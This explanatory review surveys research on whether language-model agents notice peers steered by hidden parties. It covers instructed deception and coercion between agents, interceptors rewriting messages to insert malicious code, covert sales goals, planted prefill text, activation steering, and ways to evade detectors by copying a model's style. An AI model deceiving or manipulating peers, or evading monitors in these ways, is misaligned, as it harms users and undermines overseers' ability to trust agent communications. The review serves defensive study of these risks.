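# Can Language-Model Agents Tell When a Peer Is Being Steered by a Hidden Third Party?

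## What it means for a peer to be steered, and how noticing is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in many steps, using software tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. Suppose two agents have to choose a packaging supplier for a company. The first has compared the prices of the two candidate firms. The second writes that the more expensive firm delivers more reliably and should get the contract. The first agent cannot see that, before the conversation began, an outsider instructed the second to favour that firm.

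The agent reading the recommendation is the *listening agent*. Researchers measure what it notices and how it behaves. Its partner is a *peer*, another agent in the same conversation with no formal authority over it. The outsider is a *hidden source*, which shapes what the peer writes and which the listening agent cannot see. A peer whose messages serve a hidden source is a *steered peer*, whether or not it knows about the source, and in several of the experiments the peer is sincere.

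### How a hidden source gets in

In the supplier scene, the source instructs the peer. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built five simulated workplaces around this arrangement. In each, they gave one agent a goal and explicitly instructed it to reach that goal by persuading, deceiving or coercing another agent. In three, the target is an overseer who approves or rejects requests. In the other two, the agents are peers. One pair are assistants negotiating a meeting time for their users. The other pair are AI researchers who share a forum, where one tries to draw the other's safety research in an unproductive direction.

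A source can also alter a peer's messages in transit instead of steering the peer itself. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) studies these "agent-in-the-middle" attacks, in which an interceptor rewrites messages between two honest agents. Ordinary encryption does not rule this out, because agents often communicate through a gateway or broker service that legitimately decrypts the traffic. In AutoGen, a widely used agent framework, an interceptor that rewrote messages to insert a malicious function into program code succeeded on every task in two coding benchmarks when the framework had no defence. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes teams of five agents in which one member, a coordinator unknown to the other four, edited their messages at set turns and redistributed them as updates to team policy.

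*To trust or not to trust* (2025) distinguishes instructing a peer from editing its messages. Of the known attacks it lists, one rewrites an agent's profile, the standing description of who it is and what it should do, while others rewrite or intercept its messages. A changed profile can affect everything the peer writes afterwards. If someone edits the peer's messages instead, the peer itself remains honest, and the listening agent could in principle expose the edit by asking it again over another channel.

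The last way to steer a peer is to plant material that it will read. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) gave chains of three agents 32 cases from the 2025 campaigns to recall politicians in Taiwan and asked whether each official should lose office. The first agent saw ten genuine social-media comments, selected so that most leaned the same way. It passed on only its verdict, confidence and reason. The second agent therefore received a sincere report from its peer but never saw the comments.

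### What exactly is hidden

A party behind a peer can hide that it exists, what it wants, or that it wrote the peer's words, and it may hide some of these but not others. In the supplier scene, if the peer introduces itself as the purchasing director's assistant, the listening agent knows the director exists but may not know that the director is friendly with the more expensive firm. If a broker service rewrites the peer's recommendation, the listening agent is wrong even about who wrote it.

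The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long made a similar distinction between a principal the agent never mentions and one the agent acknowledges but doesn't name. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies the doctrine to software. Under this doctrine, once an agent discloses its principal, the other party can assess whether that principal is able to perform the contract. Without disclosure, the other party can treat the agent as the principal. Similarly, a listening agent that knows a peer is acting for someone else can at least ask what that party wants.

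In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), only the motive is hidden. Personal agents assign work in a simulated company, each on behalf of a named employee. Two employees have told friends in private messages that they will not work with a certain colleague. Their agents read those messages and argue for other assignments, mostly giving reasons other than the refusal. The agents inferred that the employees wanted this; no employee asked for it. The experiments differ in what the receiving agent could not see, as follows.

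| Experiment | Who stands behind the peer | Existence | Objective | Authorship of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, research forum | The experimenters, through an instruction to redirect the work | Hidden | Hidden | Open: the peer's own words |
| Lun and colleagues | An interceptor on the message path | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Fukui | A coordinator that edits messages | Hidden | Hidden, though it had only to organise the work | Hidden |
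| Hsu and colleagues, later agents in the chain | People whose comments the first agent read | Hidden | Hidden | Open: the peer's own words |
| Taraz and colleagues | An employee with a private reason | Known | Hidden | The agent's own words, posted from the employee's account |

Related work studies human listeners. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers wrote an incentive into a chatbot's system instructions and told it never to reveal those instructions. Users knew they were talking to the chatbot but didn't know what incentive it had been given.

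### How a message reaches the model

A chat model has much less evidence of who sent an odd recommendation than a person, who can recognise a voice or look up an email's sender. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", the fragments of words that a model reads. The software around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content, and joins them into one text with special markers between them. The markers vary even between models built on the same base. For example, one model derived from Mistral 7B takes user messages enclosed in a pair of instruction markers, while another takes every message with the speaker's role in front.

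The *role label* is the tag or title that marks who is speaking. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system text is meant to outrank user text, assistant text is meant to be the model's own earlier output, and tool text is meant to be outside information, such as a web page, that the model should consider but not obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its ranking of instructions the Chain of Command.

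None of these standard labels means "peer", so the developer has to put a peer's message under one of them, perhaps with the peer's name in front. OpenAI (2024) stated in its documentation that the application, not the model, always sets the role, and that the "user" label covered both the end user's input and any other data a developer wanted to supply. An agent may therefore receive a peer's opinion under the same label as its user's instructions. How far models respect these labels is an empirical question.

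The listening agent knows a speaker only through labels and words. If someone alters a message on the way, it still arrives under the same label. Unless the application adds a check, such as a signature, the agent can only compare the words with what it already knows from earlier messages, documents and its own reasoning.

### Noticing and resisting

*Noticing* means forming the view, in reasoning or in words, that a peer's messages are unreliable, biased or not its own. The agent need not work out who is behind them. *Resistance* means keeping to the answer or action the agent would have chosen without the steering. In the supplier scene, the listening agent might do both, objecting that no delivery records support the praise and staying with the cheaper firm. It might do neither, finding the praise convincing and signing with the more expensive firm. It might resist without noticing, choosing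 the cheaper firm because it was instructed to put price first. Or it might notice without resisting, doubting the praise but still signing with the more expensive firm.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a case in which two agents noticed and resisted apparent manipulation. An email told them that someone had taken over their owner's accounts, and both called it a manipulation attempt and refused to comply. However, they verified this poorly, by asking the account that was supposedly compromised, and neither seriously considered that the warning might be true. The sender also wrote to them directly rather than through a peer.

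Agents sometimes notice a problem and go along anyway. In a scheduling experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a faulty agent with a hidden aim falsely told another that a prior commitment had fallen through. Agents changed their bookings because of such claims, sometimes after recognising that nobody had verified them. This evidence comes from only a handful of runs. *ScamWorld* (2026) has far more, although its deceiver is a fraudulent website with a concealed purpose. After raising a concern, web-browsing agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes that involved a payment (about 23%), but in only 3 of 360 that involved passwords, card details or access to a wallet. Deceived agents that voiced a concern mostly cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. That may be a rationalisation, but going along doesn't prove that an agent failed to notice, because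 it can spot a problem and conclude that it has permission or that the stakes are low.

The same caution applies to the interceptor attacks, which Lun and colleagues score by the final output. A success rate of 100% shows that the agents failed to resist, but not what they noticed. Resistance doesn't show that agents noticed the steering, either. Later agents in the Taiwanese chains drifted back towards their own reading of the evidence, although they had never seen the comments that swayed the first agent.

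Researchers therefore look for noticing separately, in an agent's reasoning, in its messages, or with a *private probe*, which is a question the agent answers outside the shared conversation, where no other agent can see the answer. How much noticing they find depends on where they look. Taraz and colleagues had a second model read complete records from 82 runs, including private reasoning, and list each point at which one agent came to doubt another's truthfulness. Of the 187 doubts it found, the agents made 62% public and raised 18% only with their own employee. The remaining 20% left no visible trace, so someone reading only the public channel would have missed more than a third of the doubts. The count includes doubts whether or not they were correct.

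Fukui used a private probe, telling agents at two points to write out everything they thought, felt or noticed. A keyword search of 260 records, covering everything the four ordinary members wrote in public and in private, found 16 possible signs that they knew of the hidden coordinator. All 16 were false positives; the word "censored", for example, referred to a discussion of Tiananmen. This is decent evidence that nobody in the team discovered the coordinator, but weaker evidence that nobody felt something was off, because the probe had no question about editing and a keyword search misses suspicions phrased in other words.

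### Measuring the two

The basic measure of resistance is the shift from an unsteered baseline. If the listening agent picks the more expensive firm in 30 of 100 runs without the outsider and in 55 of 100 with it, the shift is 25 percentage points. The baseline matters because some agents would have chosen that firm anyway. Using this measure, Smith and colleagues found that a persuasive peer made the other researcher change direction 21 percentage points more often. Hsu and colleagues compared runs of the same case with and without the planted comments. On a scale from −1 (firmly against recall) to +1 (firmly for), comments favouring recall moved the reading agent's average verdict from −0.18 to −0.01.

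A baseline can still mislead if its runs differ from the influenced runs in some other way. In the oversight workplaces that Smith and colleagues built, the influencing agent could keep arguing after a rejection, but baseline runs stopped at the first decision, so part of the measured rise comes from the overseer having more chances to approve. Reconsidering an answer can also change it, even without pressure. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), which studies pressure from users, controls for this with a neutral request to double-check.

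A small shift is not always good. If the peer had truthfully reported that the cheaper supplier was bankrupt, the listening agent should have shifted. *Vigilance* means accepting good information and rejecting bad, so measuring it requires honest peers as well as steered ones. Two rates then measure noticing. The hit rate H is the share of conversations with a steered peer in which the listening agent flags the peer. The false-alarm rate F is the share of conversations with an honest peer in which it does the same.

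The false-alarm rate can be high. Lun and colleagues used a separate language model to judge messages between agents, which reduced successful attacks to nearly zero. The judge also blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs in the CAMEL framework, but none in AutoGen.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It pictures an observer who weighs the evidence in each case and answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart the evidence from the two kinds of case lies, in units of its spread: in other words, how well the observer tells them apart. *Bias*, written c and also called the criterion, is where the threshold sits, and so how readily the observer says "yes" overall. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for language models:

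d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread in both kinds of case.

Suppose an agent flags 60 of 100 steered peers and 20 of 100 honest ones. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, its sensitivity (d′) is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. Its bias is −(0.25 − 0.84)/2, or about 0.29, and the positive sign means that it is somewhat reluctant to accuse. Now suppose that, with a warning added to its instructions, it flags 80 of the steered peers and 40 of the honest ones. Its d′ is still about 1.1, but its bias falls to about −0.29. The hit rate rises by 20 points because the agent accuses more readily, with no improvement in its ability to tell steered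 peers from honest ones.

Prompts do shift the threshold in practice. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. It did not move in the other 24, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Measured bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

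An agent that suspects everyone flags all 100 steered peers and all 100 honest ones, so its hit rate alone would make it look perfect. Because z is infinite at a rate of exactly 100%, researchers usually add half a case to each count of flags and one case to each total. Both rates then become 100.5/101, d′ is 0, and c is about −2.6. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes similar behaviour in teams of agents that choose chess moves together, some of them primed to suspect an impostor with a concealed aim. In games without an impostor, honest agents accused each other and spent their deliberation on trust instead of on the move. In another such game, three agents unanimously labelled the output of a weaker but honest teammate as deception.

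## Whether agents notice an unreliable peer from what it says

The research forum of Smith and colleagues is close to the case of a peer that seems honest but has an unseen party behind it. Two agents work out how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. The experimenters have told one of them to derail the other's work. The other agent, the target, doesn't know this or the reason for it, although its peer writes the messages it reads. After at most 16 turns, a separate language model reads the target's session and scores how far the target's work has moved in the peer's direction.

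Changes of direction rose by 21 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The rise was statistically clear in 12 of the 23 pairings of influencer and target. It exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts, while GPT-5.4 and three other models had little or no effect as influencers. The score is the same whether a target suspected nothing or had doubts and followed anyway. All the agents had neutral job descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether another role label, a statement about the peer's helpfulness or a different framing of its messages would have made the target more wary.

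Targets noticed open pressure. In the workplaces where an overseer approves or rejects requests, the overseer knew what its colleague wanted but not that the colleague had instructions to persuade, deceive or threaten. When the overseer rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that the threat had no bearing on its decision.

Overseers approved 43% of requests in deception runs that contained a false claim and 27% in those without one, though the influencer chose when to lie, so the gap may partly reflect when it chose to do so. In the scheduling workplace, where the agents are peers, an assistant told to deceive got its preferred meeting time in 69.7% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly.

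An agent can recognize a threat from the message alone, but it needs other information to tell a false statement from a true one. In the code-review workplace, influencers made claims they had no way of knowing were true about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it. The reviewer's documents neither confirmed nor contradicted these claims, and reviewers repeated them as fact.

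### Catching a liar by comparing reports

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gives the listening agent something to compare. The agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted peers, called scouts, each of which reports on part of that world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the agent that a scout may be unreliable, or which one lies. The experimenters wrote the lies, but within the scenario no third party is steering the scout.

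The listening agent can identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlap. Suppose the first scout reports that the bridge is clear and the second reports a traffic jam there. One of them is wrong, but the agent can't tell which. If the first scout then contradicts the third about the tunnel, it becomes the obvious suspect, because otherwise two scouts would have to be lying. The liar sometimes tells the truth, so the second contradiction may take several rounds to appear.

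Anthropic compared the agents with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, however badly they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. An agent that scores near "trust everyone" has gained little from the overlap, while one that scores near "learn who lies" has gained most of the available benefit.

Accuracy fell as the bad scout lied more often. On the routing task, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed near 0.85, while the less capable Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies in every scenario that Anthropic tried. Some models can therefore protect themselves from an unreliable peer without being warned, and this ability is improving.

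However, the scores only measure decisions. An agent might do well because it worked out that one scout was lying, or because it sided with the majority on each question without forming a view of any scout. In the second case, it would have resisted the lying scout without noticing the lies. The scouts also follow a script, so they never explain away a contradiction as a steered peer could. And if a peer is the only source on some point, an agent has no other report to compare with it. Siding with the majority can also be a mistake, since in hidden-profile tasks the agent with the lone dissenting fact is right.

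Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models are not disposed to act on this unless prompted. In a less scripted setting, agents sometimes began to doubt each other without prompting.

### Doubting a colleague's reasons

In the simulated company of Taraz and colleagues, each personal agent knows which employee the others represent but not the private wishes behind their arguments. Agents doubted other agents' truthfulness 187 times, across 60 of the 82 runs. They were sure in 93 cases and suspicious in the other 94. Another 26 times, an agent raised a doubt and then dismissed it. The agent for Dan, who chaired the discussion and kept asking for reasons, had the most doubts, with 62.

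About half of the doubts (95) were about the record, for instance when an agent presented a division of work as agreed and it never had been. Another 46 concerned an agent's claims about its own situation, and 27 concerned pretexts. Four triggers recurred:

- a reason that someone could easily work around, such as a calendar clash that affected only one proposed meeting time;
- a reason that mirrored the other agent's own;
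- an unexplained "only", as in "T2 is the only ticket that fits my day";
- an appeal to a decision by the manager, Mary, after Dan had reported that she refused to decide.

In one run, Carol's agent cited a ruling by Mary. Bob's agent reasoned that "this smells", then reminded the others that Mary had declined to rule.

As in the scout experiment, the agents compared a statement with something else they knew. A true reason offered in place of the real one is harder to catch this way, because it contradicts nothing. Under the same confidentiality instruction, 41% of the agents representing the two employees with a secret misdirected their colleagues using only true statements, and 28% made false claims. Yet only 32 of the 187 doubts were about pretexts or selective accounts. The count includes mistaken doubts, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

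Agents also considered the hidden motive. Alice and Carol had each privately refused to work with Bob, and in 62 of the 82 runs, one woman's agent considered whether the other might want to avoid him too. It usually started from its own employee's secret, with thoughts like "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" Dan's agent, which had no such secret to start from, considered this possibility in 19 runs.

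Bob's agent is a better test because it had no private clue, which put it in much the same position as an agent whose peer serves a hidden source. Taraz and colleagues studied its reasoning in 70 runs with a milder confidentiality instruction. In 38 of these, neither woman's agent clearly disclosed the problem. Bob's agent explicitly considered that someone was avoiding him in 8 of the 38, but dismissed the idea in 6 and left it open in 2. In one run, it dropped a correct suspicion after checking Bob's past messages with both women and finding them cordial. In the other 32 runs, one of the women's agents did disclose the problem, often in vague terms, and Bob's agent explicitly concluded that someone was avoiding him in 29 of them.

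The two sets of runs used different instructions and different methods of searching the reasoning, so 62 of 82 and 8 of 38 are not directly comparable. The difference still suggests that agents think of a hidden motive mainly when they already have a reason to. Even Bob's agent had some help, since Dan had asked for "the actual obstacle" and listed "a colleague" among the possibilities. In 7 of the 38 undisclosed runs, the agent's reasoning shows it taking the idea, or a hint of it, from that list.

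Such an inference can change what an agent does. In one run, Alice's agent proposed Carol for the job with Bob, then reasoned that Carol might also be avoiding him. It stopped pressing and privately offered to take the question to Mary together.

### Naming the culprit and finding the fault

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studies a peer whose messages stay cooperative while its actions go wrong. Four agents chat as they prepare and serve soup in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. In three-quarters of the games, the researchers gave Player 2 hidden instructions to misbehave. Player 2 still wrote its own messages, and its teammates didn't know about the instructions.

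Player 2 misbehaved in one of three ways. It agreed to one task in the chat and then did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places. In each case it did so about 30% of the time. The researchers tested each kind of misbehavior, along with honest teams for comparison, in three kitchen layouts and at two levels of monitoring. They ran 30 games for each combination, 720 in total. They describe three gates a team must pass: detection, correction and calibration.

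*Detection* means that a teammate says something is wrong, whether or not it blames Player 2. Under the milder monitoring instructions, detection took an average of 47 action steps when Player 2 broke its promises, 42 when it took over jobs and 77 when it misplaced ingredients, in games of at most 250 steps. A broken promise is easy to spot because teammates can compare the message with the action at once, whereas misplaced ingredients only show up later as a delay.

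Player 2's replies could also delay its teammates in noticing that it was unreliable. When it took over other jobs, it defended itself with remarks like "Wasn't this my job too?", and its teammates at first adjusted their own roles instead of blaming it.

Teammates eventually directed a correction at Player 2 in 88% to 97% of games, depending on how it misbehaved. These rates overstate how well they had noticed the problem player. When the software detected a stall, it called on an agent to speak without telling it the cause, and the agent's instructions required it to address one specific player by name. Player 2 delivered the tomatoes, so it was a natural choice whenever the tomatoes were late, whether or not it was at fault. In a small pilot, the researchers gave the ingredient-misplacing instructions to Player 3 or 4, who work later in the process, and teammates took 138 and 118 steps,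 respectively, to name the culprit. The researchers think teammates were blaming the players who had handled the ingredients earlier.

*Correction* means responding in a way that helps. The chat couldn't change Player 2's behaviour, so its teammates had to reorganise their work around it, which required knowing both who was involved and what had gone wrong. A single message named Player 2 and described the fault (e.g. "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes") in 61% of the games with broken promises, 54% of those with job-taking and 31% of those with misplaced ingredients. Teams named Player 2 most often in the games with misplaced ingredients, but in 64 of those 90 games they repeated the same request without adding new information.

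Soup production recovered most clearly after broken promises and hardly at all after misplaced ingredients. Heo and colleagues attribute the recovery to messages in which agents both assigned blame and diagnosed the problem. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because a fault that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around.

*Calibration* is about whether the team can be vigilant without harming itself. The stronger monitoring instructions told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and to address that player directly. These instructions raised average output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 when Player 2 misplaced ingredients and from 5.0 to 6.5 when it took over jobs, but made no significant difference when it broke promises. In honest teams, the same instructions reduced output by 37.5%, from 8.0 soups to 5.0, as agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and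 interrupted each other with corrections.

On these averages, the stronger instructions add 2.1 soups when Player 2 is misplacing ingredients and reduce the total by 3.0 when everyone is honest. They would increase the average number of soups overall only if more than about 59% of teams (3.0/(3.0 + 2.1)) contained such a saboteur.

All this depends on misbehaviour that disrupts the work. Agents may notice nothing wrong when a peer's hidden aim leaves the shared task intact. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) told ordinary agents in a simulated engineering team to flag suspicious behaviour, but these agents never flagged the teammates who had a secret objective.

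### What outside readers can tell from the words

The agents may have missed evidence in the messages, or the messages may have contained very little. One way to find out is to train a detector on many examples and test how well it does with the text alone.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that advise customers on a company's website. The company can give its assistant a goal, such as selling vouchers instead of paying refunds. The customer knows that the company exists but can't see the goal, and the assistant writes its own replies. To be sure that a goal was responsible for a recommendation, the researchers first asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend without a goal, then made the other option the goal. A detector read replies that pushed this option and had to tell whether the model was following the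 company's goal or had recommended the option unprompted.

The researchers measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Suppose three replies with a goal behind them score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two replies without one score 0.5 and 0.2. The reply with the goal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

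Detectors that had learned from assistants with an overt goal reached 94.9% on new replies of the same kind. When assistants had instructions to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the same detectors fell to 61.2%. On commercial models that they had never seen, they scored 53.3%. But detectors that had learned from covert replies reached 95.5% on them. If the scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, then

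AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The two results for covert replies, 61.2% and 95.5%, then correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4 and 2.4. The evidence was in the words all along, but a detector had to know what covert replies look like in order to use it.

Most listening agents have had no such training. When Jiang and colleagues tested two language models on covert replies without giving them examples, their AUROCs were 44.3% and 46.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Two people judged 50 covert items and got 56% and 66% right. Wider training helps a detector even with a style of concealment it hasn't seen. A detector trained on overt replies and two other covert styles reached 81.7% on the neutral-adviser style.

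Despite the concealment, detectors could still identify replies that exploited a customer's distress or money worries, with an AUROC of about 90%. An agent might therefore notice that a peer's argument is manipulative without being able to tell whether a third party is steering that peer.

Identifying the tactic and motive behind a reply is harder still. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 100 replies from a chatbot instructed to manipulate, using a list of 17 tactics and 5 hidden incentives. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the researchers was 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11.

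### When steered peers are rare

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to judge replies containing ten kinds of covert agenda, from commercial promotion to emotional manipulation. The researchers planted the agendas and made them fairly obvious. The judges saw each prompt and the reply a model had written in its own words, but not the instructions that gave the model its agenda. When GPT-4.1 knew which agenda to look for, it missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies. In the open-world test, the judges knew only that there might be some hidden intention, which is closer to the position of an agent listening to a peer. The table gives the results for four judges. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are approximate because they are calculated from rates averaged over the ten agendas.

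| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4 flagged most of the harmless replies, and o3 missed more than half of the covert agendas. In signal-detection terms, the two models had about the same sensitivity, or ability to tell the cases apart, and differed mainly in how readily they accused, though Srivastav and colleagues describe the results as opposite weaknesses. Knowing which agenda to look for raised the sensitivity of all four models to between 2.1 and 2.5. Thinking for longer didn't reliably help. QwQ-32B, one of the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, often used that reasoning to explain away a manipulative reply as harmless.

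Half of the test replies contained an agenda. Among real peers the share is probably far lower, and this changes what an accusation is worth. If π is the share of peers that are steered, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then the share of accusations that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π))

In the table, GPT-5.4's precision is 88% when half of the peers are steered. If only 100 out of 10,000 were steered, it would flag 73 of them and 990 of the 9,900 honest peers, so only about 7% of its 1,063 accusations would be correct. To make half of its accusations correct without getting better at telling steered peers from honest ones, it would have to raise its threshold for accusing so far that it caught only about 13% of the steered peers.

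Better sensitivity helps here, and it may be improving. The judges in the table are older models, and newer ones did better in the scout experiment. Training also helps. In a collection where 9.1% of replies were attempts to manipulate, Jiang and colleagues' detectors had an average precision of 67% to 69% across thresholds, compared with 9.1% for flagging at random.

Messages altered in transit pose the same problem. The receiver may have good reason to trust the sender, and the sender's honest record makes the receiver more likely to believe words the sender never wrote. The members of Fukui's teams apparently never discovered the coordinator that edited their messages. A separate checker can catch such edits, but it may also block harmless messages. Lun and colleagues found that this happened to as many as 44.2% of harmless messages. At that rate, if one message in 100 were altered, only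 about one in 45 blocked messages would have been altered, even if the checker caught every altered message. Message authentication avoids this guesswork by checking whether the text has changed since the sender wrote it.

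## Whether a steered agent can tell that its own words were altered

Message authentication protects a peer's words only after the peer sends them. It doesn't help if someone has already altered the peer's record of the conversation or the computation that produces its words. A peer that noticed such tampering could tell the others to disregard what it had said, but a peer that missed it would sincerely defend the planted view, so the listening agent couldn't detect the steering by checking for lies.

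A person can usually remember what they said, but a chat model often has only the stored conversation as a record of what it said. Anyone who can edit that record can therefore attribute words to the model that it did not write. Developers do this openly when they *prefill* a reply, writing its opening and letting the model continue.

### Planting an opinion in a model's own turn

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell planted text from their own. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, so that they knew its usual answer. Harmless questions make the results easier to interpret, because a model that disowns a planned fraud may be objecting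 to the fraud without realising that someone else wrote the plan.

The researchers then planted text arguing for the other option. They put it in the model's reasoning, in the opening of its reply, or in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final decision. While answering, the model wasn't told that a tamperer existed, what the tamperer wanted or who had written the words. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

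Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the planted reasoning, 35% of the planted openings and 9% of the planted earlier answers. It never flagged text it had written itself. When the reasoning was planted, it moved away from the planted view 48.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged more, including 89% of the planted reasoning, with a few false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

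Models that were better at spotting planted text were hardly any more likely to resist it (the correlation was 0.08). Opus 4.5 did one without the other in 40% of trials with a planted opening and 32% of trials with a planted earlier answer. With a planted opening, it flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of trials, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. With a planted earlier answer, it flagged the text but went along with it in 4%, and resisted without flagging it in 28%.

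The question about tampering came after the model had answered, so a model that flagged the text may not have noticed anything while writing. Resisting planted text can even lead a model to notice it. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a planted earlier answer, half of its explanations cited the contradiction between that answer and its new one.

### What makes a model flag the text, and what makes it revert

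To separate the effects of style and opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the planted text while keeping its position and arguments. They also planted text that agreed with the model's usual answer. The table shows how much a foreign style or an opposing view changed the odds of each response. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 4.7 would raise a flagging rate of 10% to about 34%.

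| Model | Foreign style: odds of flagging | Opposing view: odds of flagging | Opposing view: odds of reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 22.7 | × 1.7 (not significant) | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 13.5 |

Foreign style was the main reason for flagging in the Claude models. In Gemini 3 Flash, flagging depended on the opinion and not on style. An opposing view made all eight models much more likely to revert, while a foreign style had only small effects, in no consistent direction.

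A model can therefore drop a planted opinion without recognising that someone planted it, because its usual preference is stronger. This protects it less when the preference is weak. On questions that Opus 4.5 had originally answered less consistently, it resisted less often but flagged the text about as often as on other questions. In the supplier scene, a peer with no strong view of either company would be easy to sway.

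A careful source could also copy the peer's style. When the tampering text imitated five of Opus 4.5's genuine answers, the model's flagging rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Its resistance also fell, but by less.

Asking the model differently can raise detection rates a great deal. Opus 4.5 caught about 95% of planted reasoning when it could think before giving its verdict. But 97% of its explanations for flagging such text cited an odd structure, mainly a visible reasoning tag that it rarely writes when answering casual questions. A hidden source that left no such tag would be harder to catch. For planted earlier answers, which have no tag, the best questions raised balanced accuracy to only about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on planted and genuine text, so guessing gives 50%.

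### Altering the computation instead of the text

Each layer of a language model passes on long lists of numbers, called activations. *Activation steering* adds another list that represents a concept, such as "London", to push the model's output towards that concept without changing the text it reads. This requires access to the model's internals, so the hidden source would have to be whoever runs the peer or someone who has broken into its system.

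*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) shows how steering can make a model stand by words it didn't choose. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's activations while it read the original sentence, it more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Adding a different concept, or adding bread only after the reply, didn't have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against a record of its earlier intentions, which the steering had falsified. In one example, though, it found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

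Models can sometimes notice steering if someone tells them to look for it. When Lindsey told Opus 4 and 4.1 that a researcher might inject "thoughts", they noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald tested two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without steering, though there were only 30 and 50 such trials.

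Some of these reports may not reflect noticing, because steering can make a model more inclined to say yes. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, the steered Qwen model also claimed to feel as though it had hands. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the same problem in small models. When steered, Llama 3.1 8B leans towards "yes" even on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

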